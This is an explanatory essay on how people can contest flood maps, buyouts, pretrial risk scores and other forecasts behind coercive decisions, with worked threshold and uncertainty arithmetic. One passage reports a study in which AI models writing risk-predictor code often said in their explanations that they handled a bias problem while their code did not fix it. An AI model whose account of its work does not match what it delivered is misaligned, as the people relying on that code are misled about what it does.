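# Contesting AI forecasts behind coercive decisions: lessons from flood maps and buyouts

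## How a forecast leads to compulsory loss

Governments, courts and lenders often act on forecasts, and people sometimes lose a home, money or liberty as a result before the predicted event has happened. A forecast is a model's estimate of how likely a future event is for a place or a person. A coercive decision is one that people must obey or bear, such as the compulsory purchase of a house, insurance that a lender insists on, detention before trial, or the removal of a child. A coercive decision based on a forecast is awkward to appeal because there is no past event to dispute. Americans have faced this problem with flood maps for about fifty years, and families and defendants now face a version of it when officials use a statistical or AI model to assess them.

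Suppose a house on a river bend has an ordinary bank mortgage. Engineers estimate that a rare flood would raise the river there to 102 feet above sea level. Their terrain data put the ground beside the house at 101 feet, so the new map places the house in the flood zone. Once the map takes effect, the bank must require the owners to carry flood insurance. If they want to enlarge the house substantially, the town must require them to raise its lowest floor to 102 feet. The county may one day decide that nobody should live on that bend and buy the homes on the street, with or without the owners' agreement.

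### From river gauge to flood zone

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) produces the map and runs the National Flood Insurance Program, the main source of home flood cover in the United States. Congress created the program in 1968 because disaster relief was costing more and more and private insurers found flood cover unprofitable to offer on their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Residents can get the federal insurance only if their town or county writes FEMA's map and minimum building rules into its own law. More than 22,000 communities have joined, and the program had 4.55 million policies in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026).

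A river flood map starts with measurements. The US Geological Survey (USGS) records the height and flow of streams at more than 7,500 stations. Hydrologists take the highest flow of each year at a station and fit a probability distribution to those peaks, as USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* describes. They use the fitted curve to find the flow that the river has a 1 percent chance of reaching or passing in any one year. FEMA's engineers then work out how high the water would rise along the valley at that flow and how far it would spread. FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* describes how they and the agency's cartographers turn the result into boundaries on a map.

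The process centres on the 1-percent flood, which most people call the 100-year flood and the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* calls the "base flood". The base flood elevation is the height the water would reach in that flood, 102 feet in the example. The high-risk flood zone, which FEMA officially calls the Special Flood Hazard Area, is the land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding in any year.

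The term "100-year flood" is misleading enough that USGS encourages people to stop using it. In a thousand years of records, one would expect about ten floods of that size, some fifteen years or less apart and others more than 150 years apart. Smaller floods are also irregular. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years.

What the 1 percent means for a household depends on how long it stays. The chance of escaping the flood in one year is 0.99. If every year is a fresh draw with the same odds, the chance of escaping for 30 years, the length of many American mortgages, is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one such flood is therefore

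1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent. The odds do not really stay the same for 30 years, since new paving, dams and a changing climate all shift them. And 26 percent is the figure for a house at the very edge of the zone. A house low enough to have a 10 percent chance each year faces 1 − 0.9³⁰, about 96 percent, over the same mortgage. A house a little way outside the line, at 0.9 percent a year, still faces 24 percent. The first two houses carry the same legal label and the third carries none.

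The cut-off is a policy choice. Federal officials picked 1 percent in the 1960s as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too much. A different figure would have put the line somewhere else.

### What the line compels

A trigger is a rule that attaches a consequence to a forecast, and more than one trigger uses the boundary of the high-risk flood zone. Federal agencies, federally regulated banks, and the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans must require flood insurance on any mortgage in the zone. Owners without a mortgage can decline. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of New York City in which 73 percent of the homes required to have insurance had it by 2016. Among homes in the zone without a mortgage, the figure was 37 percent, about the same as outside the zone. Having a mortgage does not explain the gap, because only 37 percent of owners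 with a mortgage outside the zone had insurance. Few people seem to buy insurance because of the map alone, and the requirement seems to account for most of the extra coverage in the zone.

Until 2021, the flood zone also helped set the price of insurance. FEMA now bases each premium on the features of the individual property instead of its zone, but the zone still determines who must buy insurance. A household can therefore be subject to two federal estimates of risk for the same house. If it proves that the zone boundary is in the wrong place, it no longer has to buy insurance, but the estimate used to set the premium does not change.

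Building rules can impose costs on owners later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flood plain management criteria for flood-prone areas*, communities must require new and substantially improved homes in the zone to have their lowest floor at or above the base flood level. An older house can stay below that height for decades, until its owners plan work worth at least half the building's value or want to rebuild after a flood does that much damage. Most federal flood insurance policies include up to $30,000 towards the cost of complying, and the owner has to pay anything above that.

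The most serious consequence is losing the house. In a buyout, a government purchases flood-prone homes and demolishes them. Many buyouts are voluntary, and FEMA has a grant fund that helps communities pay for them, as well as for raising and moving houses. Governments in the United States can also use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use if they compensate the owner. A flood map leads to compulsory loss only if a local government decides that the forecast justifies taking the homes, as Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, has done.

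Some people suffer losses because a forecast does not trigger a requirement to act. Liz Barker, a midwife in Swannanoa, North Carolina, looked into flood insurance after a 2021 storm put water in her street and yard, but decided that it cost too much for what felt like a small risk. Her house was outside the high-risk zone, so nobody made her buy insurance. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the house up to the attic. Barker told ABC News (*FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance*, 2026) that water reached the gutters of 24 homes on the street and that one family had flood insurance. Her house was a false negative, meaning that the forecast prompted no action but the flood came. A false positive is a household that bears a compulsory loss although the flood would never have hit it. Neither outcome proves that the map is wrong.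 A flood rarer than the 1-percent flood will cross a correctly drawn line, and about a quarter of the program's claims come from homes outside the high-risk zone.

### Where a household can object

The path from a river gauge to an insurance bill or a buyout has five parts: data, model, probability, threshold and consequence. An owner can accept four of them and have a good case against the remaining one.

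| Link | What an owner of the house on the bend might argue | What changes if the owner is right |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The ground beside the house is at 103 feet, not 101 | One house leaves the zone |
| Model | The engineers left out a side channel that carries water away | The estimated water height falls along that stretch of river |
| Probability | The flow records are too short, or end before a dam upstream opened | The 1-percent flood itself changes, for everyone downstream |
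| Threshold | A 1 percent chance a year is too small to justify compulsion | The law changes across the country |
| Consequence | The flood risk is real, but raising the houses would deal with it | The map stays as it is and the street survives |

Objections get harder to win as they become broader. One survey can settle a dispute over ground height, but an engineer's report can't show that a 1 percent annual chance of flooding is the wrong threshold, because that choice depends on how much compulsion a country will accept for how much safety. FEMA considers only technical objections on appeal. An owner who thinks the county should have raised the houses instead of demolishing them has to argue that to the county or in court.

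Another objection is that the forecast doesn't measure what the decision depends on. Yu (2026) points out in *Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?* that the maps estimate whether water is likely to reach a neighbourhood, but not what it would do to a particular home. Two houses on one street can be in the same zone even if one is new, sound and insured and the other is old, uninsured and at the low end, where the water is deepest. A county that chose homes for demolition by zone alone would treat them alike.

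### What it means to contest a decision

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reviews responses to the Australian government's draft AI ethics principles, one of which was contestability, or being able to appeal against an algorithm. Of 116 published submissions, from companies, universities, community groups and individuals, 65 touched on appeals or redress. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they largely agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals against a decision maker with more power and information.

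The draft principle would have let people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Many respondents also wanted the right to challenge the training data, the design, the decision rules and the part that human officials play. They said that before people can challenge a decision, they must learn that someone has made it about them and that they can dispute it, get an explanation, and have a clear route to a review. Several added that a successful challenge must lead to a new decision, compensation or the reversal of the harm.

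Contestability is therefore the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Australia's robo-debt scheme, which Lyons and colleagues discuss, shows why a formal right to appeal is not enough. The scheme matched welfare payments against tax returns, rather than forecasting anything, and sent people demands for supposed past debts. For four years it left them to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients could go to an administrative tribunal, which overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole system. The government kept the system running anyway until a class action forced it to concede that the scheme was unlawful. Many people never contested their notices. On that evidence, the researchers call contestability the last line of defence and warn agencies against using an appeals process as an excuse for a careless system.

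They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which in research on algorithms means getting a different result by changing the facts that go into the model. Flood maps allow both. An owner who accepts the forecast can bring in earth to raise the site above the base flood elevation, then ask FEMA to take the building out of the zone. An owner who contests the forecast for their house can send in a survey showing that the natural ground was always high enough. FEMA has a separate letter for each case. The letter for the contested forecast is a map amendment, which removes one property or building from the high-risk zone without redrawing the map.

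### Forecasts about people

Several other kinds of forecast are now used in coercive decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of possible child neglect decide whether to investigate with the help of a score that estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. Judges in New Jersey and many other American jurisdictions receive a Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. Some police forces use software to choose places for extra patrols or people for extra attention. Since February 2025, however, the European Union has banned systems that predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. California's fire agency issued new fire hazard maps for towns and cities in 2025, and property in the mapped zones is subject to building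 standards and requirements to clear vegetation.

The fire maps work almost exactly as flood maps do. The scores for people follow the same steps: someone fits a model to past cases, the model gives a probability for a new case, an official or a rule compares that probability with a cut-off, and the loss comes before the predicted event. A parent who would never harm a child is in the same position as the owner of a house that will never flood, since neither can prove that the predicted event won't happen.

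The resemblance between flood maps and forecasts about defendants weakens when someone tries to check the forecast. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the height of land. DOEE's *Terms and Definitions Used to Discuss Floodplains*, a glossary from the District of Columbia's environment department, describes the elevation certificate, a form on which a registered engineer or land surveyor records the heights of a building and which can support a request for a map amendment. This checks only the building's side of the comparison, because the water height is still an estimate of a flood that has not happened. A defendant can check much less. Correcting a wrong entry in a criminal record is something like correcting the ground level, but nobody can measure in advance whether the defendant will turn up in court, which depends partly on choices not yet made.

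The models also differ in what they predict. Flood models predict whether a river will rise, which doesn't depend on what FEMA thinks of the neighbourhood. The Allegheny score predicts a later decision by the county's own system, so a model trained on past removals may have learned the habits of caseworkers and judges as well as the dangers to children. Crime data have a similar weakness because they depend partly on where police looked.

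Coercion can also prevent anyone from checking whether the forecast was right. If the owners on the river bend buy insurance, everyone can still see whether the river floods. But if a judge detains a defendant, no one can find out whether that person would have come to court. Because mistaken detentions mostly don't show up in the records as mistaken releases do, an agency could detain too many people for years without its own figures showing it.

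A flood map covers a whole district, so neighbours can share the cost of an engineer and the town can appeal for all of them. A risk score concerns one person, who may have to contest it alone within a day or two of arrest.

Better AI does not remove these difficulties, though AI forecasters have improved very quickly. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. These results are averages, and Wilson notes that the professionals' edge is small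 compared with the variation between questions, so bots that tie with professionals overall may still miss badly on particular questions. Tournament forecasts are also eventually checked against outcomes, but a 1-percent flood may not occur within a lifetime.

Suppose, though, that a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It covers a hundred houses on separate rivers, each with a true 1 percent chance of flooding every year. After 30 years, about 26 of the houses will have flooded, and the owners of the other 74 will have paid for insurance on which they never claimed. Their houses staying dry does not show that the forecast was wrong. If the mapmakers had recorded the wrong ground height for one of the hundred houses, and it was never at risk, the model's average would barely change, and nobody would find the error without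 inspecting that house.

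## Deciding what a forecast may trigger

Under the perfectly calibrated model, 74 owners paid for flood insurance for thirty years and never made a claim. Few people would call that an injustice, but most would if a county had demolished those 74 houses because of the same forecast. How strong a forecast has to be depends on its consequences, so whoever writes the trigger has to set a separate standard for each one.

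### From a warning letter to a demolition

The mildest thing an agency can do with a forecast is share it with the people affected. A letter telling owners that their street may flood does them little harm if the flood never comes, apart from some worry and perhaps a lower sale price. An agency can therefore send one even when the forecast is weak, and to houses well outside the flood zone.

An insurer can raise premiums in step with the estimated risk, without a cut-off, so a small error in the forecast causes a small billing error, which a refund can mostly correct. Requiring insurance takes away the owner's choice, although the owner still gets cover for the premium.

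Building limits can cost more. An owner who raises a floor to 102 feet for a flood that never comes does not get the money back, but the family keeps its home.

A buyout offer can rest on a weaker forecast than a building rule, even though it concerns the whole house, because the owner can turn it down. But if the county plans to stop repairing the road or to take the remaining houses by force later, refusal is not a real option, and the offer needs a forecast about as strong as one for a compulsory purchase. A compulsory purchase needs a strong forecast because the owner cannot refuse it, and a successful appeal after the demolition can bring money but cannot return the house.

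### The threshold rule

A simple rule from decision theory turns these judgements into numbers. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) contains the version that machine-learning researchers use. Let p be the probability that the flood hits the house within a stated period. C_fp is the cost of a false positive, here moving a family that the flood would have spared. C_fn is the cost of a false negative, leaving a family that the flood does hit. If the county acts, it makes a mistake only when the flood stays away, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Acting is better when

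p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the county should act above 50 percent.

If people judge moving a family needlessly to be three times as bad as leaving one to be flooded, then p, the probability of flooding, must exceed 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent, to justify removal. A house at the edge of the flood zone has a 26 percent chance of flooding over 30 years, so the forecast does not justify removing its owners. To defend removal at 26 percent, the county would have to hold that leaving a family to be flooded is nearly three times as bad as moving one needlessly. A house reaches a 75 percent chance over 30 years only if its annual chance of flooding is about 4.5 percent.

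The same arithmetic gives a threshold for each consequence. The cost ratios below are illustrations, and a legislature would have to choose its own.

| Consequence | Cost of acting wrongly against cost of wrongly doing nothing | Chance over 30 years must exceed | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 to 99 | 1 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Higher insurance price | No cut-off; the price follows the risk | – | – |
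| Required insurance | 1 to 9 | 10 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Building limits | 1 to 4 | 20 percent | 0.74 percent |
| Buyout offer | 1 to 19 | 5 percent | 0.17 percent |
| Compulsory purchase | 3 to 1 | 75 percent | 4.5 percent |

A 1 percent annual chance exceeds every threshold in the table except the one for compulsory purchase. Someone who weighs the consequences differently will get different figures, but would need an unusual view of how bad it is to lose a home to bring the compulsory purchase threshold close to the others. One flood-zone boundary can reasonably trigger both insurance and building rules, but it is much harder to defend as sufficient grounds for demolition.

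A county that wanted to acquire the street could reach the probability it needed by choosing a longer period. For a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one reaches 63 percent over a century and passes 75 percent at 138 years. The law should set the period beforehand, at roughly the time a household would otherwise stay.

The rule also treats a justified removal as free. A family that the flood would have hit still loses its home when the county demolishes it. If L is the cost of a removal that the flood later proves right, the rule becomes

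p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn − L)

If losing the home is half as bad as being flooded, the threshold in the example rises from 75 to 86 percent. If the two are equally bad, even a certain forecast cannot justify removal.

### Death, help and whole streets

The threshold for removal is lower when flooding can kill. If a preventable death is 100 times as bad as a needless removal, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, just under 1 percent. But p is now the probability that someone in the house dies, which is far lower than the probability that the house floods. If one flood in 200 at that address would kill somebody, the chance of a death over 30 years is about 0.13 percent, and removal is still not justified. At the low end of the street, where the water comes fast, one flood in 20 might kill somebody. The chance is then about 1.3 percent, which is above the threshold, so the county has a case for removal.

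Even then it should compare removal with a siren and an evacuation plan, which might bring the risk back under the threshold for much less. In The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, the law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson argue that the law on pretrial detention should likewise state what probability of what harm over what period justifies locking someone up, and should rule out detention when something less restrictive would do.

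When the county offers help instead of using force, C_fp shrinks, because a family that doesn't want the help loses only the time it takes to refuse. The 5 percent threshold for a buyout offer would include houses far outside the flood zone. The county would run out of money long before it reached them all, so it would have to decide whom to help first.

Judging a whole street together does not by itself change the threshold, because twenty houses multiply both costs by twenty and leave their ratio the same. But averaging the probabilities is dangerous. Suppose 15 of the 20 houses lie low and have a 96 percent chance of flooding over 30 years, while the other five, at the edge of the zone, have a 26 percent chance. The average is 78.5 percent, so the street passes the 75 percent test and five families lose homes that would have failed it individually.

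A county may still have good reasons to buy those five houses. A town may not be able to afford a road and a sewer for five households, and a river can spread over a cleared street more easily than around scattered homes. These reasons have nothing to do with the five families' own flood risk, and a county that relies on them should say so and put figures on them. Harris County faced this problem when it picked whole neighbourhoods for compulsory purchase.

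### Why a violence score rarely gets there

A flood forecast can put the probability of flooding above 75 percent for the worst-placed houses. Scores that predict violence by defendants fall far short of that, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) explains why. In most American jurisdictions, police arrest between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. The chance that a defendant flagged "high risk" will be arrested for one depends on that base rate and on the tool's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it flags people who go on to be arrested than people who do not.

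If 3 percent of defendants will be arrested for violence, the odds for any one defendant are 3 to 97. A flag from a risk tool multiplies those odds by the tool's likelihood ratio, which is roughly 2 to 6 for current tools. With a ratio of 4, the odds become 12 to 97, so the flag is right about 11 percent of the time. A court that detained everyone flagged would hold nine people to prevent one violent offence. The ratio would have to be 32 for the flag to be right half the time, and 97 for it to be right 75 percent of the time. Recalibrating the scores does not help, because it leaves the defendants in the same order. Replacing the tool with a judge's intuition does not help either, because the same formula applies to any way of sorting people.

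The 75 percent figure has some basis in law. Federal courts require "clear and convincing evidence" to detain a defendant as dangerous, and in a 1982 survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges put that standard at about 75 percent on average. Under the threshold rule, a judge who applies that standard treats a wrongful detention as three times as bad as a wrongful release, whereas detaining someone on an 11 percent flag alone implies that a wrongful release is eight times as bad as a wrongful detention.

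Members of the public don't seem to share that view. In surveys described in Inquest, an online magazine about incarceration, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The typical respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary or robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. By those answers, detaining someone for a month to prevent one serious assault prevents as much harm as it causes only if the assault was otherwise certain, because the defendant spends the month in jail whether or not the flag was right.

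Heavier policing makes a flag even less reliable. In an example with invented figures, Pollanen supposes that two groups commit violence at the same 3 percent rate, but police watch one group more closely, so its members who would not offend have more arrests and charges on file. The same flag is right about 64 percent of the people it marks in the less-policed group and 11 percent in the other.

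These limits apply to rare outcomes. Between 20 and 30 percent of released defendants are rearrested for some offence, so a tool that predicts any arrest will be right much more often. But a possible shoplifting charge is a much weaker reason to detain somebody.

### The case against deciding on individual predictions

Some researchers would go further and treat such decisions as illegitimate until the agency proves otherwise. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they studied eight systems in detail, including the Allegheny child-welfare score and COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws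 in all eight.

An accurate prediction is not enough for an official to decide what to do, because acting on it can change the outcome. A judge who sets higher bail for a defendant with a high score may make that defendant more likely to reoffend. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy decisions need only a good forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real problem that works this way. Flood insurance comes close, since buying a policy does not make the river rise. A forecast is not enough for a buyout, because the county also needs to know how families fare after they move.

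Tools also work badly in places that differ from those they were built on. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but some courts that use it see violent reoffending at less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its cut-offs lead them to detain too many people. Proper appeals are also expensive, because an agency that gives everyone an explanation, access to their data and a genuine review loses much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

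Wang and colleagues therefore want the agency to show that its system avoids these flaws, instead of leaving critics to show that it does harm. They set a higher standard when the consequences are severe, when people have no alternative, and when the system imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities. Compulsory purchase and detention meet all three conditions. The definition covers only decisions about individuals, so it leaves out software that sends patrols to particular districts and would also leave out a flood map. That exclusion seems harder to justify when a county uses the map to take a particular family's house.

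Officials have to decide somehow, and the critics accept that unaided human judgment is inconsistent and often biased, and that simple categories are crude. They still see advantages in categories that people can understand and argue over. Their example is the early American distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, which put groups such as health workers and older people first instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. A line on a flood map has some of the same merit, since anyone can see which side of it a house is on.

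Evidence from Wisconsin complicates both positions. The state's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of its scores and found that they predicted graduation well. About 97 percent of pupils in the low-risk group graduated on time, against 70 percent in the high-risk group. The benefit to pupils was uncertain. Putting a pupil in a higher-risk category may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise.

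Perdomo and colleagues then showed that the state could have chosen pupils just as well from facts about their schools and districts, without any individual scores. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Their argument rests on the assumption that help works about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

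Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) turned this into a general model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. Individual prediction costs money that could have paid for help. When the gaps between areas are wide, an agency can reach mostly needy people by choosing the worst-off areas, and even perfect individual predictions may not be worth their cost. Individual predictions do better only when areas are fairly alike and the budget is large. In simulations with household incomes, choosing by district did better around Los Angeles, and choosing by individual did better in Utah. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) note in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* that other researchers also prefer area targeting for privacy reasons.

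The result does not hold everywhere. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, objected that the model leaves out the cost of travelling between homes and assumes that local staff already know whom to skip. They used real court records to simulate door-to-door visits to prevent evictions in and around St. Louis. Although the city is among the most segregated in the country, high-risk buildings were scattered widely enough to make individual targeting worthwhile. In one scenario for St. Louis County, visits to individually chosen buildings would have prevented 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visits to whole neighbourhoods on the same budget.

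All of these studies concern help, and their lessons change when the consequence is a loss. In St. Louis County, landlords filed for eviction at about 25 percent of the buildings that the model rated high-risk and at 0.5 percent of the others. The model is therefore a very good guide to which buildings to visit, but it would be a very bad basis for punishing landlords, because they did not file at about three-quarters of the high-risk buildings. Choosing by area has the same weakness, which would affect the five families at the edge of the flood zone.

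*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026) shows mathematically that a programme can do well overall while knowing little about each person. To share out help, an agency needs to know only who falls above or below the cut-off, so large errors for people far from it do no harm. Under certain conditions, halving the allowed shortfall from the best possible allocation roughly doubles the number of observations needed, whereas halving the allowed error in estimates of everyone's benefit roughly quadruples it. The remaining mistakes cluster near the cut-off. They reduce the total benefit of a help programme only slightly, but in a coercive programme each mistake could take someone's home, and good overall results would not answer that person's appeal.

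### When nobody sees the outcome

The threshold rule depends on the accuracy of p, and using force can destroy the evidence needed to check it. After a county demolishes a house, someone can still check whether floodwater reaches the empty lot, but not how deep the water would have been inside the house or whether the family would have got out. Detention leaves even less to observe, because nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released.

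Past decisions also distort the data for the next model. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A successful intervention can even make a forecast look wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating. If the help works and a pupil graduates, the prediction looks wrong in the records.

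Part of the remedy is to train the model only on people whom officials left alone. To predict the danger to a child if it does not investigate, a county should train the model on past reports it did not investigate. According to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), the data must include the facts on which caseworkers based their decisions, and caseworkers must have left alone some families of every kind. For example, if judges have always detained defendants with a certain record, the data cannot show what such people do when free.

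Zhang and Coston also asked 11 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for such risk predictors. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models made the correction in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones made it in 23 percent of their answers. In 57 percent of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, 99 to 100 percent of answers were right. An agency that has AI build its risk tool should therefore specify all three in the request and have someone read the code.

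Back-testing means running a model on past events using only the data available beforehand. Engineers can take the map that was in force before a major flood and count the flooded houses inside and outside its flood zone. One river provides few such tests, but a hundred river gauges with thirty years of records each should show about thirty 1-percent floods between them. If they show sixty, the maps understate the risk. Neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so a hundred gauges provide somewhat less evidence than a hundred independent ones would. Back-testing a detention score is harder because past records don't show what detained people would have done if released.

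Comparing similar people whom officials treated differently can fill some of that gap. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below a risk cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the label. In American courts, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang compared defendants who came before stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. Pollanen cites their finding that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points.

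That result is relevant to the strongest objection to Pollanen's figures, that they come from released defendants, who are probably less dangerous than the ones judges keep in jail. Even if the true rate of violence were 6 percent instead of 3, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for its warnings to be right half the time, and current tools reach 6 at best. But the comparison between judges covers only defendants about whom judges disagree, so it provides little evidence about those every judge would detain.

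Comparisons are easier with homes. Owners who refuse a buyout stay, as do those just outside the buyout area, so a county can record any damage later floods do to their houses, allowing for differences in ground height. If more owners want a buyout than the budget allows, the county can draw lots among those at similar risk. This sets a fair order and creates a comparison group. Wang and colleagues favour partial lotteries for scarce goods but doubt that they suit bail.

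An agency that does all this in private is still checking its own work. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Outside researchers measured 0.63 in 2021, and Epic later stopped selling that version.

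An auditor of a coercive system needs more than the AUC, which stays the same however rare the event is. Pollanen estimates that when a tool has an AUC of 0.70, about 70 percent of its flags are correct if the event happens to half the people assessed, but only about 10 percent are correct if it happens to 3 percent of them. Pollanen wants agencies to publish how often flags are correct at the cut-off they use and how many people they detain for each offence prevented, with separate figures for each demographic group. For a buyout, the auditor would also need the period the county chose, the cost ratio behind its threshold and the flood history of the houses left standing.

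## Stating how uncertain the forecast is

A county that may take a house only if the house's chance of flooding exceeds 75 percent usually has only a rough estimate of that chance. Flood engineers can estimate how uncertain it is, but residents seldom see this information because the law requires a definite boundary and the map shows only that boundary.

### Where flood maps go wrong

The edge of a flood zone lies where the estimated water surface meets the ground, so an error in either height moves the edge. The Technical Mapping Advisory Council, a panel of specialists that Congress created to advise FEMA, reviews the sources of error in its *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

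FEMA often took ground heights for its early flood maps from general-purpose USGS maps, which in many places were accurate only to within five feet or worse. Newer maps use lidar, which measures the ground with laser pulses from aircraft, and FEMA now typically requires accuracy of one to two feet. On flat land, where a valley floor might rise 1 foot in every 100, a two-foot error still moves the edge of the flood zone by 200 feet.

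The water height is harder to estimate. Few gauges have run long enough to record several rare floods. Engineers can use data from similar rivers nearby, but much of the uncertainty comes from the randomness of the weather, and more spending cannot remove it. The settings of the river model add further uncertainty. The standard calculation assumes that debris does not block bridges or culverts, and it usually leaves out ice jams, failed levees and erosion of the channel during the flood. Logs piled against one bridge can flood houses that the model predicts will stay dry.

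Any one place on the coast has too few severe storms on record to fit a curve to. Engineers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts instead choose about 200 to 400 representative storms, give each a probability and simulate the water each would push ashore. Two competent teams can choose different storms and get different flood heights. Even the most advanced of these models leave out rainfall during the storm and beach erosion.

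All these methods also rely on the past being a fair sample of the future, which climate change makes doubtful. Current and former employees cited in Undark's *U.S. Flood Risk Maps Are Badly Outdated, But Trump Slows Reforms* (2025) say FEMA has told its staff to stop work on future climate risks.

### Fifty years of floods, worked through

Suppose that the gauge near the river bend has recorded the highest flow of each year for 50 years. The peaks average 100 cubic metres per second, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40. A hydrologist can fit a Gumbel curve, a standard distribution for yearly maximums. Federal practice favours a different curve, the log-Pearson Type III, but the Gumbel is easier to work by hand. On it, the 1-percent flow lies K standard deviations above the mean, with K = 3.14:

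100 + 3.14 × 40 ≈ 225

Another 50 years on the same river would have given a different mean and spread, and so a different answer. The standard error, the typical size of that difference, is

SE = s/√n × √(1 + 1.14K + 1.10K²) = 40/√50 × 3.93 ≈ 22

A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, from about 189 to 262. If hydrologists computed such an interval from each of many 50-year records from this river, about nine in ten of the intervals would contain the true 1-percent flow.

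That interval is wide, running from roughly the 30-year flow (189) to roughly the 320-year flow (262) on the fitted curve. If we treat the error as a shift of the whole curve up or down, a house exactly on the edge of the zone has a yearly chance of flooding between 0.3 and 3.2 percent. Its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, usually given as 26 percent, is then between 9 and 62 percent.

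The error shrinks only with the square root of the record's length, so halving the error would take 200 years of measurements. The interval covers only the uncertainty from which 50 years the gauge recorded. It assumes that the Gumbel curve is the right shape and that the climate is steady. If every annual peak grew by 10 percent, a flow of 225 would have a 1.9 percent chance each year instead of 1 percent, and the standard error would not reflect the change.

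### Why the houses near the line are the ones to contest

If the river is 12 feet deep at a flow of 225, its surface is at the 102 feet shown on the official map. In a wide channel, depth grows roughly with the 0.6 power of the flow, so the interval for the flow gives a water surface between about 100.8 and 103.1 feet. On the gently rising valley floor described above, that range covers a strip about 230 feet wide. The map shows a single line through that strip, and the lender's form allows only a yes or no answer to whether the building is in the zone.

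An owner whose ground is at 95 feet has no reason to appeal, since the 1-percent flood covers the house at both ends of the interval. An owner at 110 feet has nothing to appeal against. The house on the bend, with its ground at 101 feet, is inside the strip. Its chance of flooding over 30 years is about 55 percent on the fitted curve, and 22 and 92 percent on the shifted curves. If a survey shows that the ground is actually at 103 feet, the central figure drops to about 10 percent. The survey removes the uncertainty that comes from the terrain data and costs the owner far less than a new river study, but no owner can remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 years of flood records.

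Winning a challenge does not make the house safe. Ground at 103 feet is outside the zone but still within the range of plausible heights for the 1-percent flood, so an owner who no longer has to carry insurance would be wise to keep it.

Under the illustrative 75 percent threshold for compulsory purchase, 55 percent does not justify taking the house and 92 percent does. If the county can choose which figure to quote, it can justify either decision. It needs a rule, set in advance, for which part of the range applies to each consequence.

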